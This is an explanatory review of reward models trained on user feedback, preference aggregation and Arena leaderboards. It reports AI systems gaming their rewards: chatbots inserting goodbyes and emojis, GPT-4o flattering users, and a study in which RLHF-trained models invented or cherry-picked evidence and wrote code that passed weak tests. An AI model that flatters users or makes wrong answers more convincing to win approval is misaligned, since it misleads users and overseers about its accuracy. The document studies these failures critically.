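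But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. If each extra goodbye had earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%. They are better understood as one visible sign that the chatbot was exploiting the reward model, and there may have been others that were harder to see. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a chat but not in the middle.

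Another Meta team had similar trouble with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. The team found the same bias towards endings, and three others. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the models favoured wordy answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score a message by recognising the use. The models also relied too much on the mood of earlier turns.

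Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They used two of them, one for thumbs-up and one for continuing the chat, only to help select finished answers as training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared how engaging the answers were.

That reward could also fail to predict what users did. A reward model trained on annotated user conversations rated the twelfth version of the chatbot higher than the previous one 70.7% of the time, but use per active user fell by 2.9% in a week-long A/B test. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, had rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats such disagreement as a warning. It also aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. This limit is sensible, but it is based mainly on this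 one failure.

The team also found that the chatbot came to use more emojis even when the reward model couldn't reward them. They removed all emojis from the answers before scoring them, yet the average number per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Copying may also partly explain why Meta's other chatbot kept saying goodbye after doing so once.

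### Clicks, retries and return visits

Companies were training reward models on user behaviour before Meta published its results. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, trained one for the subject lines of emails that each contain one user's post. It had always used the first few words of the post as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT wrote the subject lines instead, they were more informative, but visits to the site fell by 6.5%. Visits fell by 2.8% when the prompt told ChatGPT to extract a phrase from the post.

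Nextdoor then sent the same post to different groups of users, some with ChatGPT's subject line and some with the old one, and compared how often people clicked. Posts where the click rates differed by more than 10% became about 50,000 training examples. The reward model picked the line with more clicks 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the old line would have been right about 60% of the time, because ChatGPT's line won only 40% of the examples. Even so, when the reward model chose between the two lines for each post, visits rose by 1% compared with the old method. Judging by its reported error rates, it chose ChatGPT's line for only about a fifth of posts, so it helped largely by keeping the old line for the rest.

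Nextdoor's labels have an advantage over hearts because both groups received the same post, so a difference in clicks had to come from the subject line or from chance. But a click mostly measures curiosity. In one example, a subject line beginning "My boyfriend decided to leave me" beat "Good morning neighbors." Choosing the highest-scoring of five ChatGPT subject lines raised the average reward score by 42% over a single line but brought no clear gain in engagement, though Zeng and colleagues think a technical problem in that experiment may have hidden one.

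Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, compared reward models trained on different user reactions. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking, a second to predict whether the user would accept a message without pressing retry, and a third to predict both. The chatbot wrote several candidate messages each time, and the reward model chose which one to send. Separate groups of new users tried each reward model for 30 days, and another group used the chatbot without a reward model.

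| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues write that longer conversations translate into higher retention, but in their own table the longest conversations did not bring back the most users, which is a good reason not to use length as a substitute for retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the second and third rows may not really differ. Pressing retry is close to a judgement, because the user has read the message and wants a different one, whereas people may keep talking to correct the chatbot.

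Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the messages they rated, so a low rating carries more information than a high one. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be chance, while one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%.

User behaviour also depends on things that aren't in the text that a reward model scores. Adding one second of delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3%, nearly as much as the retry model lengthened them. A user who returns to an entertainment app after 30 days has presumably enjoyed it, but enjoyment is different from getting help with a practical task such as a tax return.

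### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving live reactions began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, more recent data, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It believes the thumbs data probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

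An invented example shows how the weight given to an extra signal, here thumbs feedback, can change which answer wins. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. With equal weights, the same scores make the flattering answer win by 0.75 to 0.60.

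OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to make launch decisions measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so this one relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the training had rewarded.

Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because the figures showed that users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

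The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even when the A/B test looks good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

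Neither account reports results from training the same update without the thumbs data, so how much the data contributed to the problem is unknown. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Long-term satisfaction is hard to reward, because the company learns about it weeks later and can't easily tell which answers were responsible. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes one approach, for a mental-health chatbot called Ash. A model reads a finished conversation and predicts whether the user will return. Ash is trained to raise this prediction along with signals related to the user's welfare, which limit the ways it can raise the prediction. Earlier research on Ash linked heavier use to greater improvement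 on a depression questionnaire, but people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using it. The approach also shares the weakness of P[Love], because the chatbot learns from predicted visits instead of real ones.

### When users don't react

All these systems have to interpret silence, which doesn't always mean dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a simple product:

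Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is inclined to react to that kind of answer, and Y is 1 if the user reacts. If Y* is 1 with probability p and T is 1 with probability t, the reaction rate is p × t.

Suppose 90% of users like a plain answer about rice, and 0.1% of those who like it give it a heart. Suppose 60% like a warm goodbye, and 0.5% of those who like it give it a heart. Then 0.09% of all users give the rice answer a heart, and 0.30% give the goodbye one. A reward model that treats every user who doesn't react as dissatisfied will score the goodbye more than three times as high, although fewer users like it.

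Thumbs are also biased because dissatisfied users are more likely to leave them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a correction for estimating what share of a company's answers are good. The method sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of feedback. Suppose a product gets 9,000 cooking questions, with 90% good answers, and 1,000 tax questions, with 60%. If users leave thumbs on 1% of the cooking answers and 9% of the tax answers, each topic gets 90 thumbs. The raw average is 75% positive, but the weighted average gives the correct 87%.

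The correction assumes that, within a topic, users are equally likely to leave feedback on good and bad answers, which is doubtful. If 90% of cooking answers are good but dissatisfied users are twice as likely to react as satisfied ones, only 82% of the ratings on those answers will be positive, and weighting the topics can't fix that.

Wang and colleagues' own method, ImplicitRM, tries to correct each answer separately. For an answer without a reaction, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

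P(liked | no reaction) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Two answers might each have an 80% chance of pleasing the user. One contains code, which satisfied users copy 90% of the time. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability that they liked it drops to 29%. The other is friendly conversation, which satisfied users copy only 10% of the time, so not copying it lowers the probability only to 78%. ImplicitRM starts with rough estimates of p and t, uses the formula to divide each answer that wasn't copied between "liked" and "disliked", retrains both estimates on the result and repeats. The estimate of p becomes the reward model.

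Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with known preferences, hiding most of the labels to imitate implicit feedback. They measured R², the share of the variation in preferences that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best earlier correction | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

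Most of the improvement comes from no longer counting a lack of reaction as dislike, and several older methods already avoid this error. ImplicitRM does only slightly better than the best of them.

A deeper problem with the method is that reaction data determine only the product of p and t. A reaction rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users like an answer and 10% of those react, or that 10% like it and 80% of those react. Cai and Li had the same problem in separating careful voters from strong models, and they assumed that the company would measure one of the two quantities independently. Wang and colleagues' proof that their method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct.

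Their tests may not show how serious this problem is. As they describe it, the simulation made all liked answers equally likely to get a reaction, whatever their kind, so it seems to leave out the bias that makes goodbyes look better than recipes. Even the sparsest simulated feedback had reactions to 10% of liked answers, while Meta's users leave hearts on about 0.2% of the messages they like, assuming they like half of the chatbot's messages. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer, since this would measure p directly.

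### Learning from the user's next message

Users also react in words, as when someone rejects an answer and explains why by writing "no, I meant brown rice". Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) trained reward models on such messages from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with chatbots. They had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

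To get enough positive examples, Peng and colleagues also counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. This is risky because people also ask follow-up questions when an answer was incomplete. They left out messages that remained unclear and ended up with 186,000 answers labelled on a scale from 1 (rejected outright) to 4 (clearly satisfied). The last answer in a conversation has no follow-up, so this method misses satisfied users who then leave, whereas hearts cluster at the end of conversations.

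The reward model estimates the probabilities that an answer's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, because the labels mean the same thing in every conversation.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | PPE, Arena votes | PPE, correct answers |
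|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 84.8% | 51.4% | 64.6% | 62.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 54.0% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

WildReward was slightly worse at predicting Arena votes but better at identifying correct answers, especially on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which test whether style and length distort a reward model's scores. This makes sense if people trying to get something done complain about mistakes that a visitor to Arena would not notice. But WildReward also started from a newer language model than its competitors, and the comparison doesn't separate that advantage from the effect of the data.

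Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user had objected to a justified refusal, and they corrected the labels. These cases made up only 0.3% of the labels, but correcting them raised a smaller WildReward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on test pairs where the refusal should score higher. It also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

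Reward models also did better when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users. A company with millions of users therefore has an advantage over one that hires a few hundred annotators, even if each user's feedback is less careful.

Peng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on WildReward's scores. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.1% to 41.3%, compared with 37.9% for a chatbot trained with the conventional reward model ArmoRM. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. The mathematics result is stronger evidence, because AlpacaEval relies on an LLM judge, and such judges can fail to recognise what users' feedback contributes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use people's feedback, yet LLM judges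 frequently preferred the answers written without it. The judges often failed on the same cases that the models could not fix without a user's help.

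## Whose preference does a single score represent?

Feedback from more users also brings more disagreement, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer only one score. If half the people asking about rice want a two-line fix and the other half want to understand starch, the model has to combine their preferences into that score. Developers rarely choose the rule for combining them, because it comes with the Bradley–Terry model.

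### How the fit combines votes

When people disagree, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), assuming unlimited votes and that every pair is compared equally often. The result holds because fitting makes each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins, and an answer can have more expected wins than another only if its score is higher.

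Suppose 51% of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

A wins both its head-to-head votes, but B gets the top score. The fitted scores also predict that 67% of users would choose B over A, when only 49% do, and collecting more votes wouldn't correct this.

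B is a reasonable compromise if the developer can give everyone only one answer, because nobody ranks B last, while 49% of users rank A last. But B wins only because C is in the data. Without C, A beats B by 51% to 49%. A developer can therefore change which of two answers scores higher by adding a third, even though nobody has changed their mind about the first two.

The rule also rewards dishonest voting. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A would win.

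A more serious fault is that votes don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 points, the average user gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of users vote against the answer that mentions the grants.

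Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons, however many, can always rank answers by their average benefit. The Bradley–Terry fit does rank them correctly if disagreement acts like random noise of equal size for every answer. Giving little weight to strong feelings can also help by limiting the influence of a small group with extreme demands.

Switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem, because DPO pools everyone's votes in the same way (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they see a bigger difference between the options.

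### Different voters, identical votes

Leaderboards combine votes with the same formula. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two imaginary electorates that vote on six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different ranking, but every pair of models still splits the voters 60 to 40.

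The Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f for both electorates. In the first, the top three are the models that 40% of the voters like least. In the second, every voter's favourite is among the top three. If each visitor voted only once, Arena could not tell the two electorates apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that researchers cannot identify hidden types of voter from pairwise votes and need people to rank at least three answers.

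Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for whether a leaderboard leaves out a large group of voters. A list of the top k models fails if more than 1/k of voters prefer the same model outside the list to every model on it. In the first electorate, the top three fails because 40% of voters prefer f to all three, and the limit is 33%. Moving f to second place would fix this, since every voter's favourite would then be in the top two.

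They applied the test to simulated voters based on Arena data from 2025, with 20 models and 20 groups of voters, one for each of the most common types of prompt. The Bradley–Terry top five failed when voters in the same group had fairly similar rankings, and the top four also failed when those rankings were nearly identical. When rankings varied widely within groups, every list passed. The researchers' own ranking methods passed in every case.

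The groups in the simulation are types of prompt, so it is weak evidence that Arena's ranking leaves out real people. Someone who writes both code and poems belongs to two groups and can look up a separate leaderboard for each task. The new methods would also be hard for Arena to adopt. They need several votes from each person, on pairs chosen based on earlier votes, so Arena couldn't apply them to its existing data. The version with a mathematical guarantee replaces the limit of 1/k with roughly 64/k, which rules out nothing for lists of up to 64 models.

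### Who votes on Arena?

Arena describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but the voting data it has released doesn't include their age, gender or occupation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that slightly more than half of the conversations from mid-2025 were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages.

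Earlier conversations were less varied in language. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection released in 2023, and found that 76.3% were in English and 1.8% were in Chinese. There was one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. By comparison, an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English and 19.4% use Chinese.

*Search Arena* (2025) traced the IP addresses of 11,650 people who compared chatbots that search the web. They came from 136 countries, led by the United States (18.7%), Russia (9.9%), Germany (5.9%) and China (5.5%). An IP address can show the wrong country, especially where people use foreign servers to get round restrictions, but the people comparing chatbots were clearly not all American.

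Arena's voters also bring different tasks than ChatGPT's users do. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, sorted English-language Arena battles by topic and compared the shares with published figures for ChatGPT. In mid-2024, coding and mathematics made up 25% of battles on Arena, about twice their 12% share on ChatGPT. A year later the shares had fallen to 17% and 5.1%, so these topics were over three times as common on Arena as on ChatGPT.

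Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters, which fits these topics. The French government's comparison site seems to attract a similar crowd. *compar:IA* (2026) says the site's visitors tend to be already interested in AI and may write short prompts to test the models when they have no real task.

### Do rankings change with the voters?

Researchers can recruit a more representative sample by paying participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific, which recruits research participants. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each person chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns and then compared them. The researchers weighted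 the results to match census data.

These participants used the chatbots quite differently from Arena's visitors. Most conversations (71.5%) were searches for information, health was the most common subject, and only 2.4% were requests for technical help.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Many of the others moved up or down depending on who was voting. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

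Some of this movement is chance. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so a typical model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them, and many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect ethnic and political groups at least as much, so the larger differences between age groups are probably real.

Petrova and colleagues also asked participants which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, and 65% of these comparisons ended in a tie, compared with only 10% when participants chose an overall winner. A clear overall preference may therefore contain very little information about safety.

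HUMAINE covers only two countries. PRISM, the dataset of conversations on controversial topics, has people from 75 countries, but only about 1,500 of them, so it can't rank many models reliably within each country. Even large samples can have too few votes in some groups once researchers divide them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later HUMAINE release with 174,000 votes. When it compared 15 models by ethnic group, the largest group had 14,266 votes and the smallest had 1,392, or about 13 for each pair of models.

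Small groups are also the main weakness of a study of Arena voters' languages. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka et al. (2026) used votes to rank 52 models separately by language family. The top five models' ranks differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of those five, ranked last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

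Language probably matters, since a model can be fluent in English but clumsy in Arabic. But the study ranked models from groups with as few as 50 votes, so a model could come last after losing a battle or two. It also tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are. The language groups differed more in their ratings than randomly drawn groups did, but that comparison is fair only if the random groups were equally small.

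Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because someone else made the opposite choice between the same two models. That figure need not be alarming, since it occurs whenever the favourite in each pair wins 64% of the votes, which is normal for models 100 points apart. They then count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in a set predicts it with enough confidence, and show that a set of five can cover over 96% of votes, against 21% for the single overall ranking. This test is too easy, since one confident ranking and its exact reverse would cover nearly every vote.

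The evidence on topics is stronger. Caoui estimated how an answer's traits affected votes on different kinds of prompt. Complex language helped answers about mathematics and coding but hurt most answers that gave practical advice. Models with high scores on coding benchmarks did better on technical prompts but, other things being equal, worse on writing and casual conversation. An overall Arena rating may therefore be a poor guide for someone who mainly wants advice or help with letters.

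### Reward models for groups and individuals

A company can serve different tastes by offering more than one model. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because users still preferred the older model's style. A developer can also specify whose preference the reward model should predict.

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected 1.37 million preference pairs from 187 Reddit forums, using the Stanford dataset's timing rule, and put the forum's name in front of each question. They then trained one reward model with the names and one without.

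| Subject | Forums | Training pairs | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The forum's name raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points. It helped least in science and finance, perhaps because the question already shows which community is asking. The effect seems to have been clearer in chatbots that Kumar and colleagues trained on these pairs. People preferred answers written for the right forum, and giving the chatbot the wrong forum's name made its answers worse. The data averaged about 7,300 pairs per forum, far more than a single user could supply.

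Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on individual preferences. For each of 2,830 questions, they had a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet these criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria, giving the first type 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

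The best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues present this as a limit on how well current models handle personal preferences, but the general-purpose judges and reward models in the main test saw nothing about the user, so they could only guess what most people would want. The rejected answers also scored lower for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0), which gave the judges another clue to the right answer.

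Reward models designed for personalisation did worse, with accuracies between 49% and 68%. The benchmark has only one question per user, but some of these methods were designed to learn from several. Ma and colleagues could also retrieve ten items from the user's history for each question, but simply adding these to an ordinary reward model's input made the model less accurate. Two of the personalised methods still beat a plain Bradley–Terry model of the same size by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society questions, but not on art questions.

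Siththaranjan and colleagues' own approach needs no information about users. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, with an average m and a standard deviation d. In one version,

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If A's average is 0.5 higher and both standard deviations are 0.2, 96% of people should prefer A. If both are 1, only 64% should. A large d warns the developer that people disagree about an answer, though it doesn't show who disagrees or why.

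One test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the unsafe answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the low end of that range, did so on 13.4%. It predicted which answer annotators found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Judging answers by the low end works better for safety than for matters of taste, because it also marks down answers that some people love and others dislike.

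### Would personal reward models flatter users?

Personal reward models could make flattery worse. Arena's voters as a group only modestly favour answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on one person who nearly always picks the more agreeable answer would learn a much stronger preference for agreement, because no one else's votes would weaken it. Personalisation could also isolate people. A chatbot trained to write what each political forum would upvote might give a conservative and a liberal different accounts of the same law, each confirming what that reader already believed.

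Defenders of personalisation can reply that a shared reward model also encourages flattery, and everyone gets the kind the majority likes. Developers could also personalise only length, tone and the amount of background explanation, and keep a shared standard for accuracy and safety. Ma and colleagues' results give this approach some support, because the answers written to meet personal criteria scored 4.94 to 4.99 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Adapting an answer to its reader therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate.

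But that benchmark wasn't designed to cover users who want a chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief. Style and content are also hard to separate. If a chatbot leaves out its doubts to please a user who likes confident answers, it changes what it tells them as well as its tone. An experiment that followed users for months could show whether a shared standard for accuracy is enough to prevent this.

### What people want besides good answers

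Perfectly predicting which answer someone prefers would not predict which assistant they use, because people also choose assistants for other reasons. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025 and asked them to rate the importance of nine reasons for choosing each one, from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest (4.06), followed by speed (3.86) and suitability for their work (3.83). Claude's users rated suitability for their work (3.84) and answer quality (3.80) about equally. DeepSeek's users rated recommendations from other people highest (4.02), and Grok's users rated its content policy highest (3.69).

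Users were about equally satisfied with Claude (3.80), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78). Among the 170 people who gave complete information, 82% used at least two assistants, so many may not have a single favourite. Habit may also affect satisfaction, since ChatGPT users who had started with it rated their satisfaction at 4.16, compared with 2.82 for those who had tried another assistant first. Blind votes deliberately remove the effect of this loyalty, which makes them fairer to new models but worse at predicting what people will use.

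The survey had 388 responses, mostly from online technology communities, and only 45 people rated Claude and 26 rated Grok. It can't show how common these reasons are among the public. But its respondents probably resemble Arena's voters, so it suggests that even people who like comparing models care about more than the answers.

Caoui adds that Arena's votes don't reflect prices, the effort of switching or connections to other products, such as Gemini's integration into Gmail. Speed may affect votes a little. Caoui found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, won fewer votes than other models with similar benchmark scores, and attributed this to the wait. But the data didn't include response times, and Scale AI found that its users preferred slower answers.

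## Do the answers people prefer help them?

People who choose an assistant for its speed or price usually get what they wanted. The user who votes for the long rice answer wants better rice but won't get it. That user is voting sincerely, and a perfectly representative sample of voters would cast many more votes like that one.

People can sincerely vote for an answer that doesn't help them, for three main reasons. They may be unable to check it, as when someone who knows nothing about starch can't tell that advice to stir is wrong. They may vote before trying the advice, which would have shown them the mistake. Or they may like an answer that does harm later. Someone who has treated a friend badly may be glad to hear that it was the friend's fault, and may still be glad after the friendship ends. A fact-check or a second vote after dinner could have caught the cooking mistake, but neither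 would do much in the friendship case if the person still thinks the advice was good.

### Answers that voters can't check

Early evidence suggested that programmers often missed mistakes in answers about programming, even though they should be good at checking them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, first posted in 2023, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with answers written by people. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. In a small follow-up, 12 programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The programmers liked its thoroughness and polished language, but still chose the human answers most of the time. The study therefore shows that polish can hide an error, but not that programmers usually prefer the more polished answer.

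Training on human approval can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. The reward for the reading questions came from reward models, one of them trained on Arena votes, while the reward for programs depended on a few simple tests of the kind a reviewer might try. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

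After the training, people approved more answers, although the chatbots had not become more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. One chatbot started to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its answers. The other wrote code that was harder to read and passed a reviewer's simple tests but failed thorough ones.

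This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a chatbot gets half its answers right. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. That rate rises to 75% if the chatbot gets 70% of its answers right. It also rises to 75% if accuracy stays the same but the wrong answers become convincing enough for reviewers to approve 60% of them. Training rewards both changes equally, and on questions that are too hard for the chatbot, making wrong answers more convincing may be the only way to raise approval.

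These chatbots were far weaker than current ones, and the tests used as a reward had obvious gaps. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce convincing errors, but not how common they are in today's products.

In July 2026, Arena published a much larger study of voters' blind spot, for which it checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles on its main text site and 40,000 on its search site. AI agents searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated these estimates against a set of verified claims. On the text site, 87% of claims were true. Models did best on mathematics and worst on legal and government questions.

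Even if 87% of claims are correct, many answers can contain a false one. Models made an average of five checkable claims per answer. If errors were spread randomly, about 50% of answers with five claims would contain at least one error (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in weaker answers, so the real share should be lower, but voters will still see many mostly correct answers that contain an error.

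Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' ratings from votes and their ratings for factual accuracy. Nearly every company's models have become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's have steadily become more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025. The correlation could be weak even if voters care about facts, because it compares whole models. If leading models differ little in accuracy, other differences will decide most votes. Voters also rightly dislike unhelpful refusals, even though these contain no false claims.

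Visitors can now switch on a ranking that combines the two signals. For each battle, Arena compares the average probability of truth in the two answers and turns the gap into a partial vote between 0 and 1. Apart from a small technical term, the ratings then minimise

L = (1 − w) L_votes + w L_facts,

where each L on the right is a Bradley–Terry loss and w is the weight on accuracy, 0.25 by default. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true on the whole and loses when they are false.

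In the rice example, seven of answer B's eight tips are sound, so A might score higher on accuracy, with an average of 1.0 against about 0.88 for B. But an average treats all claims as equally important. An answer with one dangerous error among twenty claims gets 0.95, while an answer with one harmless slip among ten gets only 0.90.

### Do experts agree with Arena's voters?

Surge AI is much harsher, claiming that Arena's visitors skim for two seconds and click on whatever looks impressive. It went through 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer contained the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, which the voter could have worked out with a calculator. In another, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz*, which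 is much harder to check without the film.

Surge sells human labelling, so it competes with Arena's free votes, and it used its own judges. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes or treated ties, which makes the 52% disagreement rate hard to interpret. If every vote had a winner and the judges also had to pick one, random choices would disagree 50% of the time, and Arena's voters would have agreed with Surge's judges no more often than chance. If both could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", random choices among the four options would disagree 75% of the time, and 52% would mean some real agreement.

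If voters weren't even trying and clicked at random, nobody could predict their votes. Arena's own reward model predicted 75% of recent votes that picked a winner, so most voters must be responding to something in the answers. But votes would also be predictable if voters consistently preferred longer, more confident answers.

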